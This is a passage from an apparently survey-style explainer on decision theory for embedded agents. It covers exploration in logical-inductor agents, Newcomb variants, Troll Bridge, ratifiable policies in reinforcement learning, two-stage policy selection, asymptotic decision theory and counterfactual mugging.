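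An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on, if that day ever comes. An agent that maximises expected reward, and starts out 50 per cent sure that the day will never come, tries the second action early on. If it tries on day 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the day will never come, and it stops trying for good. That is sensible given its beliefs, but if the action starts to give a reward on day 10,000, the agent never finds out.

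Both groups propose leaving the dangerous exploration to someone else. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that sometimes lets a mentor choose for it, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. Plaut and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations, assuming that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Its average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero.

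A mentor who sometimes picks the ten would settle the rich trader's contracts and so correct A's estimate. A mentor who never presses the button leaves A's estimate of the button untested, so A needs some other reason not to press it. An agent that Kosoy described in 2019 would not press the button, because it takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there.

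## What does an exploring agent choose in Newcomb's problem?

In the five-and-ten problem, exploration works because a ten-dollar bill is worth 10 dollars whether or not anyone expected the agent to take it. In Newcomb's problem, most of the money depends on what somebody expected. To see what exploration teaches an agent there, Garrabrant added a large reward for being predicted to take the smaller bill. If the reward is 1,000 dollars, the agent A receives on day n

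U_n = A_n + 1,000 × P_n(A_n = 5).

A gets the bill it takes, plus $1,000 times the probability the inductor assigns to A taking the five. Taking the five is like taking one box, and taking the ten is like taking both. The inductor that guides A is also its predictor, so the predictor has exactly the same information as A.

### Five dollars more, whatever the forecast

Suppose A follows the price rule with ε = 0.01. If the price of the sentence saying A takes a particular bill is below 1 cent, A takes that bill. Otherwise, it takes the bill with the higher estimate. Let q be the day's price of "A outputs 5".

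| Forecast q | The five pays | The ten pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 995 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 505 | 510 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 20 |

Suppose A starts by taking the five on ordinary days. It explores on about one day in a hundred, so q is about 0.99, and an ordinary day pays 995 dollars. When A explores by taking the ten, it receives 1,000 dollars, so its estimate for the ten rises above its estimate for the five and it switches. As the inductor learns this, q falls towards 0.01. An ordinary day now pays 20 dollars and exploring by taking the five pays 15, so A never switches back.

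This happens with every logical inductor. As in the five-and-ten problem, the price rule makes both conditional estimates accurate, and in the limit they are 5 + 1,000q and 10 + 1,000q. From some day on, A takes the five only when the rule forces it to, and the price of "A outputs 5" tends to 0.01. If A explores on 1 per cent of days, it earns 19.95 dollars a day on average. If it explored equally often but took the five on all other days, it would earn 995.05 dollars a day.

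### Why the forecast doesn't move

An evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because taking one box is evidence that the box is full. For A to prefer the five, it would have to expect a forecast more than half a percentage point higher given that it takes the five than given that it takes the ten, since half a per cent of 1,000 dollars is the 5 dollars it would give up. But the inductor has already posted q when A acts, and A can read it. The forecast is therefore the same whichever bill A considers, so A does not prefer the five.

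If A explored by tossing a coin, the result would give it no information about q. Under the price rule, A's choice and q are slightly correlated, but in the wrong direction. A takes the five when q is just below 0.01 and the ten when q is at or above 0.01, so the forecast is slightly lower on the days when A takes the five. This difference shrinks to zero.

Garrabrant attributes the problem to the two reasons an exploring agent can take an action. The inductor can foresee that A will take the five when the five has the higher estimate, but not when the exploration rule requires it. A doesn't normally take the five, so its data on that action come only from exploration. A therefore learns only what happens when it takes the five unexpectedly, while the reward goes to an agent that takes it as expected.

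A longer record can contain the right information. Suppose that A habitually took the five for 1,000 days and then the ten for 1,000 days, exploring on 10 days in each period. It received an average of 985.20 dollars when it took the five and 29.80 dollars when it took the ten. An agent that compared these averages would take the five. A takes the ten, because its inductor also has each day's price, and among days with the same price the ten always paid 5 dollars more.

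### A predictor that foresees exploration

Now suppose the predictor runs a much more powerful inductor, which can compute A's day-n prices and determine whether A will explore. A receives the bill it takes, plus 1,000 dollars if the predictor forecast that A would take the five. The forecast is always right, so taking the five pays 1,005 dollars and taking the ten pays 10, even on days when A explores.

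If A usually takes the ten, it earns 10 dollars a day until it explores by taking the five and receives 1,005 dollars. It then switches to the five, and whenever it explores by taking the ten, it receives only 10 dollars, which confirms its choice. Garrabrant's post says A would settle on the ten here, but this looks like a slip, since the same sentence says that exploring into the five is rewarded and exploring into the ten is punished.

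Over many days, each habit earns the same average amount from both predictors. If A habitually takes the five, the stronger predictor gives it 1,000 dollars on 99 days in a hundred, and the equal one gives it 990 dollars every day. Including the bills, A averages 995.05 dollars a day with either predictor. If A habitually takes the ten, it averages 19.95 dollars a day with either. The predictors differ only in how they spread the reward over exploration days and ordinary days, but that difference leads A to learn opposite habits.

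A learns to take the five if the predictor foresees more than one in two hundred of A's explorations. Suppose A usually takes the ten, and the predictor foresees one exploration in a hundred and forecasts A's usual action the rest of the time. An exploratory five then pays 5 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 15 dollars on average, against 10 for the ten, so A learns to take the five. A predictor with the same power as A foresees none of the explorations, so an exploratory five pays only 5 dollars.

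### A predictor that the agent can simulate

A predictor can also be weaker than the agent, a case known as Agent Simulates Predictor. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* credits the case to Gary Drescher and a formal model of it to Vladimir Slepnev. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) sets it up with logical inductors. The agent can run its inductor to day n, but the predictor can run it only to an earlier day, such as n/2. The predictor fills the box in proportion to the probability it assigns to the agent taking one box, or fills it completely if that probability is above a cutoff such as 95 per cent.

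The predictor is still a good one in the long run. If the agent settles on either action, the forecasts eventually become correct. But the agent can repeat the predictor's whole calculation before it acts, so it knows what is in the box. In the version with bills, A receives

A_n + 1,000 × P_{n/2}(A_n = 5),

and the second term is a number that A can compute. The ten is better by 5 dollars, exploration confirms this, and A settles on the ten. The predictor foresees the habit, though not the explorations, and A earns about 20 dollars a day. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) gives the same diagnosis: exploration fails in such problems because the predictor can't tell when the agent is exploring.

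| Predictor | With a habit of 10: usual ten, exploratory five | With a habit of 5: usual five, exploratory ten | A settles on | A's average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, foresees exploration | 10, 1,005 | 1,005, 10 | the five | 995.05 |
| Equal, uses A's own price | 20, 15 | 995, 1,000 | the ten | 19.95 |
| Weaker, A can simulate it | 20, 15 | 995, 1,000 | the ten | 19.95 |

A thus loses about 975 dollars a day by having as much computing power as its predictor, or more.

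For agents that search for proofs, the strength of the axioms matters as well as the search time. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* works through two cases with the usual prizes of 1,000,000 and 1,000 dollars. In one, the predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger than Peano arithmetic. The agent searches in Peano arithmetic, but for much longer. Because the predictor's search is finite, the agent can retrace it and prove what the predictor did. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays 1,001,000 dollars, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the best payoff it can prove is 1,000 dollars from taking both, so it still takes both. This argument has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

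In the other case, the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic without a time limit, and the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can't repeat the predictor's unlimited search, but ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. The agent can therefore prove that it takes one box exactly when the predictor finds a proof that it does, so taking one box pays 1,000,000 dollars. If ZFC is consistent, the agent can't prove that any action pays more, so it takes one box and the predictor fills that box.

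A commenter on the post suggested that taking both boxes may be right when the predictor has stronger axioms, because the agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's are consistent and so has no reason to trust the forecast. Logical inductors avoid this problem. According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger axioms, after which the agent and predictor differ only in computing time.

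### An equal that imitates the agent

Two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 dollars each if both cooperate and 1 dollar each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 dollars and the other gets nothing. Suppose A plays against an opponent of equal power that tries to imitate A. The opponent forecasts that A will cooperate with probability q, and then cooperates with that same probability. A can expect 3q dollars from cooperating and 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q dollars from defecting, so defecting is better by a dollar whatever q is.

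If A starts by cooperating and explores on 1 per cent of days, cooperation pays 2.97 dollars and an exploratory defection pays 3.97, so A learns to defect. The imitator gradually learns this too and stops cooperating, and A ends up with about 1.02 dollars a day instead of 2.98. Garrabrant notes that A sees its opponent defecting more and more, but A treats this as independent of its own action.

A uses the evidential formula, but its exploration removes the correlation that would make cooperation look good. Evidential reasoning usually has a better reputation in such games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, builds its agents on an evidential theory partly because it allows kinds of cooperation that causal decision theory rules out.

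If A instead played against an exact copy of itself, the copy would read the same price, so it would explore on the same days and always make the same move. A would find that cooperating pays 3 dollars and defecting pays 1, and would learn to cooperate. If the copies explored by tossing separate coins, they would learn to defect, a problem Slepnev raised.

### A bridge that punishes exploration

In Newcomb's problem, exploration misleads an agent as a side effect of how the forecast works, whereas the Troll Bridge problem penalizes exploration directly. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for a payoff of 0. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, which gives a payoff of −10, but not if the agent crosses because it thinks crossing is best.

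An agent that starts out thinking the bridge is dangerous will cross only when it explores, and every crossing will confirm that belief. More surprisingly, an agent that reasons logically will stop crossing even if it starts out optimistic, a result the post *Troll Bridge* credits to Sam Eisenstat. The argument uses Löb's theorem. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

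1. Suppose B is provable and the agent has found the proof. It then values crossing at −10 and staying at 0.
2. If it crosses anyway, it can't be because crossing looked best, so it must be exploring.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and B is true.

So if B is provable, B is true. This reasoning can be formalized in the agent's axioms, so by Löb's theorem they prove B. Once the agent finds the proof, it crosses only when it explores. The proof uses no facts about the bridge except the troll's rule, and it would still work if the explosion cost a millionth of a dollar.

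*Troll Bridge* claims that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor could cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop permanently once it notices this proof. The post omits the proof for inductors, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives only a sketch that its author had not checked in detail.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) examines how an agent comes to believe a sentence once it has been proven. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, even a trader with a small budget can buy any number of shares of a proven sentence, because it can't lose in any world that is still plausible. It can therefore outbid a rich trader that is trying to keep the agent crossing. The post changes the rule so that the size of a trader's order depends on its wealth, and argues that a sufficiently rich trader could then keep the agent crossing. This argument relies on a conjecture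 about gamblers with unequal fortunes and on the assumption that news of explosions doesn't arrive sooner than news of safe crossings. The altered algorithm is not quite a logical inductor, because traders that increase their bets fast enough can exploit it, but the post argues that it keeps the properties proved for logical inductors.

The same loophole affects Garrabrant's rich trader in the simplest five-and-ten problem. Once a proof appears that taking the ten pays 10 dollars, a small trader can buy enough shares to outweigh the rich one. As with Eisenstat's point about provable payoffs, this doesn't help if the agent chooses before the proof appears.

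Researchers disagree about how much Troll Bridge shows. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) calls it an unfair test because a troll that punishes exploration can defeat almost any learning method. Exploration lets an agent separate causes from correlations, much as a randomised trial does. The post exempts Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration step, but a commenter replied that a Thompson sampler also randomises and so is vulnerable too. The post's author then agreed that a troll could target a Thompson sampler by blowing up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the agent's top-ranked action.

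Comparison with a plain learner that only averages its rewards shows what the logical argument adds. The plain learner explores on 1 per cent of days, choosing its action by a coin toss. If it starts out crossing, nearly all its crossings are deliberate, so its average reward for crossing is about 9.90 and it keeps crossing for ever. If it starts out staying, it never learns to cross. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) finds this behaviour unfortunate but understandable, since it depends on the learner's starting beliefs, but finds it troubling when an agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start.

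### What reinforcement learners can settle on

Plain learners do have trouble with the equal-power version of Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate the reward for each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's environments, rewards can depend on both the learner's action and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

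In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, one box pays 10 with a probability equal to the policy's probability of taking one box, and otherwise pays 0. Two boxes always pay 5 more. The predictor can read the policy but not the day's random draw, so it is in the same position as an inductor forecasting A. Bell and colleagues remark that in most versions, the predictor instead forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy. An ordinary decision process can represent those versions with a reward that depends only on the action.

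A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the learner is following that policy. Always taking one box is the best policy, but it isn't ratifiable, because a learner that does so would get 15 instead of 10 by taking both. Always taking two boxes is ratifiable, because a learner that does so gets 5 and would get nothing by taking only one.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. The theorem assumes that, in the limit, the learner almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Common learning rules meet the second condition if the learner tries every action infinitely often and the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy. If the limit policy were not ratifiable, it would use an action that was worse than another,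 given that policy. Accurate estimates would eventually show this, and the learner would move away from the policy.

Without enough exploration, the theorem requires only that the actions the learner takes be equally good. A learner that always takes one box meets that condition trivially, so it may earn 10 a day forever and never find out about the 15.

In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect every time, as A ended up doing against its imitator.

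A ratifiable policy exists in every environment that responds smoothly to the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts you will be. The reward for surviving is 10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that has one favourite action and explores 1 per cent of the time never mixes evenly. While it favours Damascus, Death waits there, so Aleppo gives a higher reward and the learner eventually switches its favourite to Aleppo. Death then waits in Aleppo and the learner eventually switches back, so its policy never converges.

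Softmax learners, which choose more evenly when their estimates are close, can do better. In simulations of an uneven version of the problem, they reliably found the right mixture as long as their randomness faded slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which softmax learners almost surely fail to converge, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable mixture. The researchers suspect that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, when a loss scores −10 and a win scores 1, but only simulations support this.

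The theorem allows a learner that mostly takes one box without ever settling on it. Suppose its estimates are averages over all its past rewards and it starts by favouring one box, which pays about 10. Each exploratory choice of two boxes pays about 15, so the learner eventually switches to two boxes. The predictor reads the new policy at once, and two boxes now pay about 5. Their average soon falls below 10, and the learner goes back to one box. About half of its two-box choices pay 15 and half pay 5, so with 1 per cent exploration it takes two boxes on only about 2 per cent of days. If it starts by favouring two boxes, it stays there, since exploratory choices of one box pay almost nothing. A can't profit from this lag, because its estimates use today's price, not an average over days when the price was different.

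Driverless cars face a milder form of the problem. Bell and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers can't tell which. On careful days the car has fewer accidents and its journeys take only a little longer. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut in front of the cars, and the journeys take much longer than in the experiment.

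Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) later tried a different kind of learner in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They cite the ratifiability result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly instead of relying only on learned action values. Their agent keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses what does best under the least favourable one. They report that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The implementation is a proof of concept for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes, and they give the agent a model of the type of environment it is in.

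### Is the agent wrong to take the ten?

A causal theorist can defend A. On any day the forecast is fixed before A acts, and the ten pays 5 dollars more. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues for taking both boxes whenever the predictor only uses statistical patterns, as a realistic one would. He makes an exception for nearly perfect predictors, which he thinks would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. The person deciding could not then tell whether they were the real participant or the simulation, so he concludes that causal decision theory itself recommends one box. Neal writes about human participants, but if his reasoning carries over to programs, it recommends the same choices that A learns, which are the five against the stronger predictor, which runs A's calculation, and the ten against the equal and weaker ones.

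Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem also explain why A's evidential formula agrees with the causal one here. He requires that participants not know the prediction, and that what they do know leave the predictor equally likely to be right about either choice. Neither condition holds for A, because it knows the forecast. When q is 0.01, the forecast favours the ten, so it is accurate if A takes the ten and inaccurate if A takes the five. An evidential theorist who could see the forecast would also take the ten.

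The evidential theorist therefore objects to how A came to be in this position. Agents that habitually take the five earn 995 dollars a day, while A earns 20. A's estimates were supposed to account for what its choice reveals about the forecast, but A gathers its evidence by acting in ways the forecast can't reflect, so an agent built on the evidential formula chooses as a causal agent would.

The causal theorist can answer that A would get 15 dollars, not 995, by taking the five today. Only a long run of fives would raise the price, and it would cost A 5 dollars a day until the price rose. An agent that cared about its total income would have an ordinary causal reason to pay that cost, but Garrabrant's agent cares only about the current day's payoff. Neal likewise assumes that participants have no interest in influencing future predictions.

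This answer doesn't fully meet the complaint, because a forecast need not depend on A's past choices. An inductor can learn from A's source code and from similar programs, so a program that would take the five can benefit on its first day. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) treats this as the central issue. Its causal diagram for Newcomb's problem includes an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, and the comparison between theories depends on the strength of that effect. The effect is very strong in Garrabrant's problem, so someone choosing which program to run has a causal reason, worth about 975 dollars a day, to pick one that habitually takes the five, even though a causal agent already running would take the ten.

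A program that ignored its estimates and always took the five would do even better against the equal predictor, earning close to 1,005 dollars a day. But it would also take the five in the ordinary five-and-ten problem, where nobody rewards it for being predictable.

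## Can the agent learn what happens when it acts predictably?

To do well whether or not predictability is rewarded, an agent has to learn what it earns when the predictor can anticipate its choice. It can't learn this by exploring at random.

One remedy is to explore on a schedule that everyone can foresee. If A took the five on every hundredth day, and the predictor knew this, the forecast on those days would be close to 1 and A would receive 1,005 dollars instead of 15. *Predictable Exploration*, a 2017 post by the researcher Abram Demski, describes two difficulties with this approach. The first is that A's own inductor can also foresee the schedule, so its estimate for the bill A leaves can stay wrong, as in the five-and-ten problem. The second arises in games, where an opponent can exploit a predictable move. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, an opponent that knows A will cooperate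 today can safely defect, and A learns that cooperating leads to a poor outcome.

### Exploring over policies

To prevent exploitation, Demski has the agent try out policies instead of single actions. In a game where both players move at once, a policy can set the agent's probability of cooperating based on its forecast of the other player. Demski's NicerBot policy estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate, then cooperates with a probability higher by a small amount ε.

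Take the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs (3 dollars each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 for a lone defector and nothing for its partner). An opponent that cooperates with probability q, and whose q NicerBot forecasts correctly, can expect

1 + 3(q + ε) − q = 1 + 3ε + 2q dollars,

as long as q + ε is at most 1. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that never cooperates gets 1.15 dollars and one that cooperates 95 per cent of the time gets 3.05. Always cooperating brings 3 dollars, so the best reply falls just short of full cooperation. The extra ε matters most when two NicerBots meet. If each only copied the other's probability, any level of cooperation would sustain itself, including none. With the extra, they push each other up to full cooperation.

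Suppose A adopts NicerBot now and then, and the other player can see when it does. The other player should cooperate on those days, so A learns that NicerBot gets good results and starts to use it on ordinary days too.

Demski admits that not every opponent would cooperate reliably. An opponent built like A treats the forecast of its own move as fixed, so it still gains a dollar by defecting, and it defects against NicerBot. A shrewder opponent might defect to get better terms. Suppose it cooperates half the time with partners who always cooperate, and defects against everyone else. With a partner who always cooperates, it averages 3.50 dollars and the partner averages 1.50. Mutual defection would give A only 1 dollar, so A would learn to always cooperate with this opponent.

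Policies also let an agent learn when to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, a player whose move is known in advance loses, whether the move is heads or tails. An agent that tried only predictable single moves would never discover that mixing them is better. It can discover this by trying the policy of tossing a coin, because an opponent who knows that policy still can't foresee the tosses.

### Letting an earlier stage choose

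The inductor must still be unable to foresee which policy A will try. Demski's solution splits the decision between two stages of the same inductor, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* works it out. On day n the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor only to an early day f(n), much smaller than n, and estimates what each policy on a list would earn if the agent adopted it.
2. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate. A small fraction of the time it adopts another policy instead, using the early stage's own prices as the source of randomness.
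3. It runs the inductor on to day n and does what the policy prescribes, given the day-n prices.

At the early stage, the inductor can't predict when A will explore, so every policy on the list keeps a positive probability and the estimates stay accurate. But anyone who has run the inductor much further can recompute the early prices and see which policy A adopted, including on the days when it explored.

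In the game that pays A_n + 1,000 × P_n(A_n = 5), suppose that running the inductor to day m takes 2^m steps and that f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n. Recomputing the early stage then takes about n steps, which a trader can do by day n, so the day-n price reflects the policy A has adopted. "Always five" earns 1,005 dollars a day and "always ten" earns 10. The early stage learns this from exploration, and A settles on the five. If A explores by taking the ten on 1 per cent of days, it averages 995.05 dollars a day, the same as it earned against the predictor that could foresee exploration.

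The same policy wins against a predictor that A can simulate. That predictor runs the inductor to day n/2, far beyond f(n), so it has also learned A's policy and forecasts the five. By day n, A knows that the 1,000 dollars are there and that taking the ten would bring it 5 dollars more, but its policy still takes the five. If the predictor instead pays the full 1,000 whenever its probability for the five is at least 95 per cent, the best policy takes the five just over 95 per cent of the time and earns about 1,005.25 dollars.

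In the ordinary five-and-ten problem, the early stage picks the ten because "always ten" earns more than "always five". The agent can still use the computing it does after day f(n). If the second bill's value takes a long calculation to find, the agent can follow a policy of taking that bill whenever the day-n price of "it is worth more than 5 dollars" is high.

The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but not too fast. When the list is long and the estimates are noisy, the top-ranked policy is likely to be one that the early stage has overrated. A trader can correct this by betting that all the policies near the top are overrated, provided the list is short enough for it to go through them in time.

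### How early should the first stage be?

If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, A chooses its policy on day 1,000,000 using the inductor's beliefs from about day 20. If the inductor needs a thousand days to form reasonable beliefs, A chooses badly until day 2^1000. A faster-growing f gives A better information, but it may give A too much. Against the predictor that stops at day n/2, if f(n) were later than that day, A would already have the forecast when choosing its policy and would see that the ten pays 5 dollars more.

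An agent can also learn too much too early in other ways. Demski imagines an agent whose creator reads its code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An early stage that doesn't yet know whether the agent exists will choose a policy of planting flowers. If the early stage already knows from the agent's axioms or senses that the agent exists, planting seems to have only a downside, and a slower f doesn't help.

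Demski wants to use the earliest stage at which the agent can choose sensibly, but he says it isn't clear what "sensibly" should mean, and he calls the whole procedure a "dirty hack". One reader suggested adding stages, with each earlier stage used to decide how to use the next. Another replied that every added stage guards against knowing too much by giving control to a stage with less knowledge. No choice of f appears to help with the troll that blows up the bridge when the agent explores, because as long as f keeps growing, the proof that crossing is bad eventually becomes available at the early stage.

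Agents that rely on proofs can't easily use two stages. Demski considers an agent that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic and faces a Newcomb predictor with stronger axioms but much less time than the agent. If the agent stopped very early, it could reason that there would be a short proof that it takes one box, that the predictor would find this proof, and that the million would therefore be in the box. The agent would only need to know that the predictor could find the proof, without having to trust the predictor's axioms.

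But the agent should stop early only in problems like this one. To recognise them, it has to prove two things by the same point in its search: that it is still early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, and that the predictor's search never reaches a false result, which means the agent can't collect both prizes by thinking longer. Because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, Demski thinks it very unlikely that any point in the search allows both proofs. An inductor learns to trust stronger axioms without such a proof, so there is probably a period when it already trusts the predictor and the predictor can still foresee its choice.

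### Judging single actions with later knowledge

In the two-stage procedure, the later stage only carries out a policy and never estimates what would happen if the agent took an untried action. Nisan Stiennon, who calls exploration by an early stage "early exploration", was interested in agents that use everything they know to make such estimates. But a later stage can work out that the early stage didn't explore today. It is then certain which action the agent will take, and its conditional estimates for the other actions are as unreliable as before.

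His *An environment for studying counterfactuals* turns this into a test that doesn't involve inductors. The agent receives a probability distribution that correctly describes its own behaviour (a fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists), and an observation from which it may learn whether it will explore. It must predict what would happen if it took each action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest expected payoff, but occasionally an exploratory one. A good agent earns a high payoff and accurately predicts the result of the action it actually took.

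Suppose there are two envelopes, one with 10 dollars and one with 5, and the observation reveals which is which and whether the agent will explore. An agent that ignores the observation can compute conditional payoffs, because in the original distribution it sometimes takes each envelope, but it values both at 7.50 dollars. An agent that updates on the whole observation knows which envelope holds the 10 dollars, but it also knows which one it will take, so taking the other has probability zero and its conditional payoff is undefined. The agent could use the information about the envelopes and ignore the information about exploration. Stiennon's framework also covers observations in which the two can't be separated so easily, and his post leaves open how an agent should handle those.

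In another proposal, Stiennon borrowed from differential privacy, which adds enough noise to published statistics about a group that nobody can infer one member's record. Such noise might let an agent use most of the information in a later stage while hiding the part about the agent's own action. He later acknowledged flaws in the proposal.

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, changes the market instead. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Each day, for each possible action, every trader places the bets it would make if the agent took that action, and the algorithm sets a separate list of prices. The agent takes the action whose prices give the highest expected payoff. When the algorithm calculates each trader's gains and losses, it counts only the bets for the action the agent took.

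The agent no longer divides by the probability of its own action, so every action has a well-defined estimate. But the estimates can be just as wrong. When the input is "five", the rich trader bets correctly that A receives 5 dollars. When the input is "ten", it bets incorrectly that A receives nothing. Because A takes the five, the algorithm scores only the correct bets, and the trader keeps its money. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to have this fault and offers it as a baseline for better ones.

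### Choosing among models of the problem

Asymptotic decision theory, which researchers developed in late 2016, needs no exploration. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes an agent that starts with a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models of its situation, called embedders. An embedder is a program that takes a strategy and returns the payoff that the strategy would earn. Each day the agent does the following:

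1. It inserts itself into each model and discards the model if the payoff it then expects differs from the payoff it expects in reality by more than a small tolerance.
2. For each remaining model, it estimates how much the best strategy on the list would earn.
3. It picks the model that promises the most and plays that model's best strategy.

If a model predicts higher payoffs than the agent then receives, the agent stops using it. Within a model, the agent can't go on underrating a strategy it never plays, because it can run the model on that strategy and see the result.

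Suppose A plays against the predictor that it can simulate, and its list holds two models. The "linked" model substitutes a strategy for A both as the player and as the subject of the forecast, so "always five" earns 1,005 dollars and "always ten" earns 10. The "fixed" model substitutes the strategy only as the player and keeps the forecast of the real A. Both models give the correct payoff for A itself, so A discards neither. If q is the real forecast that A takes the five, the best strategy in the fixed model is to take the ten, for 10 + 1,000q dollars. This exceeds 1,005 only when q is above 0.995, so A takes the five when the forecast is below 0.995 and the ten when it is above. "A takes the five" is therefore a diagonal sentence, and its forecast tends to 0.995. A earns at least about 1,000 dollars a day, compared with about 20 for the agent that explores over actions.

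The lists must be finite because the agent is optimistic. Suppose an infinite list contained, for every number k, a model in which each of the first k presses of a button gives an electric shock and every later press gives a reward. However many shocks the agent had received, some model consistent with them would predict a reward on the next press, so the agent would press the button forever.

The original argument for the theory was meant to show that the agent's choice within a model does at least as well as every strategy on the list, but it also relies on a false assumption, that a mixture of two equally good strategies is as good as either. In a game where you win 1 if you make the same move as a copy of yourself, always playing left wins 1 and so does always playing right, but tossing a coin wins only half the time if the copy tosses its own. One of the theory's inventors accepted this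 correction. The 2018 post conjectures that a repaired version of the guarantee holds under a stricter condition on the models, but its author suspects that the conjecture is false.

### A reward for what the agent would have done

Asymptotic decision theory still evaluates strategies using the inductor's expectations on the day of the choice. Garrabrant devised a problem in which any agent that does this loses money, even if its estimates are perfect.

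Each day a fair random process sets a bit b_n to 0 or 1. A's inductor P learns the bit by day n. The predictor has a much more powerful inductor, Q, but it learns the bit only much later, so on day n it gives each value a probability of one half. It also knows exactly what A would do for each value. With the same dollar amounts as before, A receives

U_n = A_n + 1,000 × b_n × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0).

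When the bit is 1, A collects the reward if the predictor thinks that A would have taken the five had the bit been 0. When the bit is 0, A receives only the bill. Four policies are possible:

| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always five | 5 | 1,005 | 505 |
| Five if b = 0, ten if b = 1 | 5 | 1,010 | 507.50 |
| Ten if b = 0, five if b = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.50 |

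The best policy gives up 5 dollars on half the days to gain 1,000 on the other half. An agent that chooses after seeing the bit never finds this policy, because taking the ten pays 5 dollars more that day whatever the bit is. When the bit is 0, A can't get the reward. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what A would have done with a 0, so today's bill doesn't affect it.

Exploration confirms both conclusions. Assume that A explores on 1 per cent of days, and that whether it explores with one bit is independent of whether it would have explored with the other. On days when the bit is 0, an exploratory five pays 5 dollars and the usual ten pays 10. On days when the bit is 1, the five pays 15 on average and the ten pays 20, since the predictor expects a five with a 0 only 1 per cent of the time. This holds even if the predictor foresees every exploratory choice, because the loss from taking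 the five with a 0 and the gain it brings with a 1 never fall on the same day. A settles on the ten and averages 14.95 dollars, while the best policy, with the same rate of exploration, would average 502.50.

Before learning the bit, A would want to commit to the best policy. Garrabrant considers this a serious fault in a theory of choice, because an agent following the theory would prefer to replace it with another. He compares the problem to keeping a secret. If you refuse to answer certain questions only when you have something to hide, your refusal gives you away. It can therefore be worth refusing even when you have nothing to hide, and poker players bluff for a related reason.

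The two-stage procedure solves the hidden-bit problem. On day f(n), the inductor has not yet determined b_n and prices each value at about one half. It can therefore estimate each of the four policies at its average, and the procedure picks the third. On day n, A reads the bit and follows that policy.

### When the agent could compute the hidden fact

The bit in Garrabrant's problem is random, so an early stage can't predict it however fast it computes, but the question is harder if the bit is a digit of π. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a powerful predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for 10 dollars. On tails it gives you 100 dollars if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 45 dollars, but once you have seen heads, paying only loses you 10. If Omega uses a remote digit of π as its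 coin, asymptotic decision theory doesn't pay, while the two-stage agent pays as long as its early stage can't compute the digit. For digits that are easier to compute, the two-stage agent needs a slower-growing f, which gives it an early stage that can compute less.

Demski had earlier proposed an agent that needs no early stage, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017). The agent judges each strategy by its average payoff over a whole sequence of problems. If Omega uses successive digits of π, paying earns more on average than refusing. But if the designer includes only the problems whose digits count as heads, the same agent refuses. The proposal also assumes a correct account of what each untried strategy would have earned.

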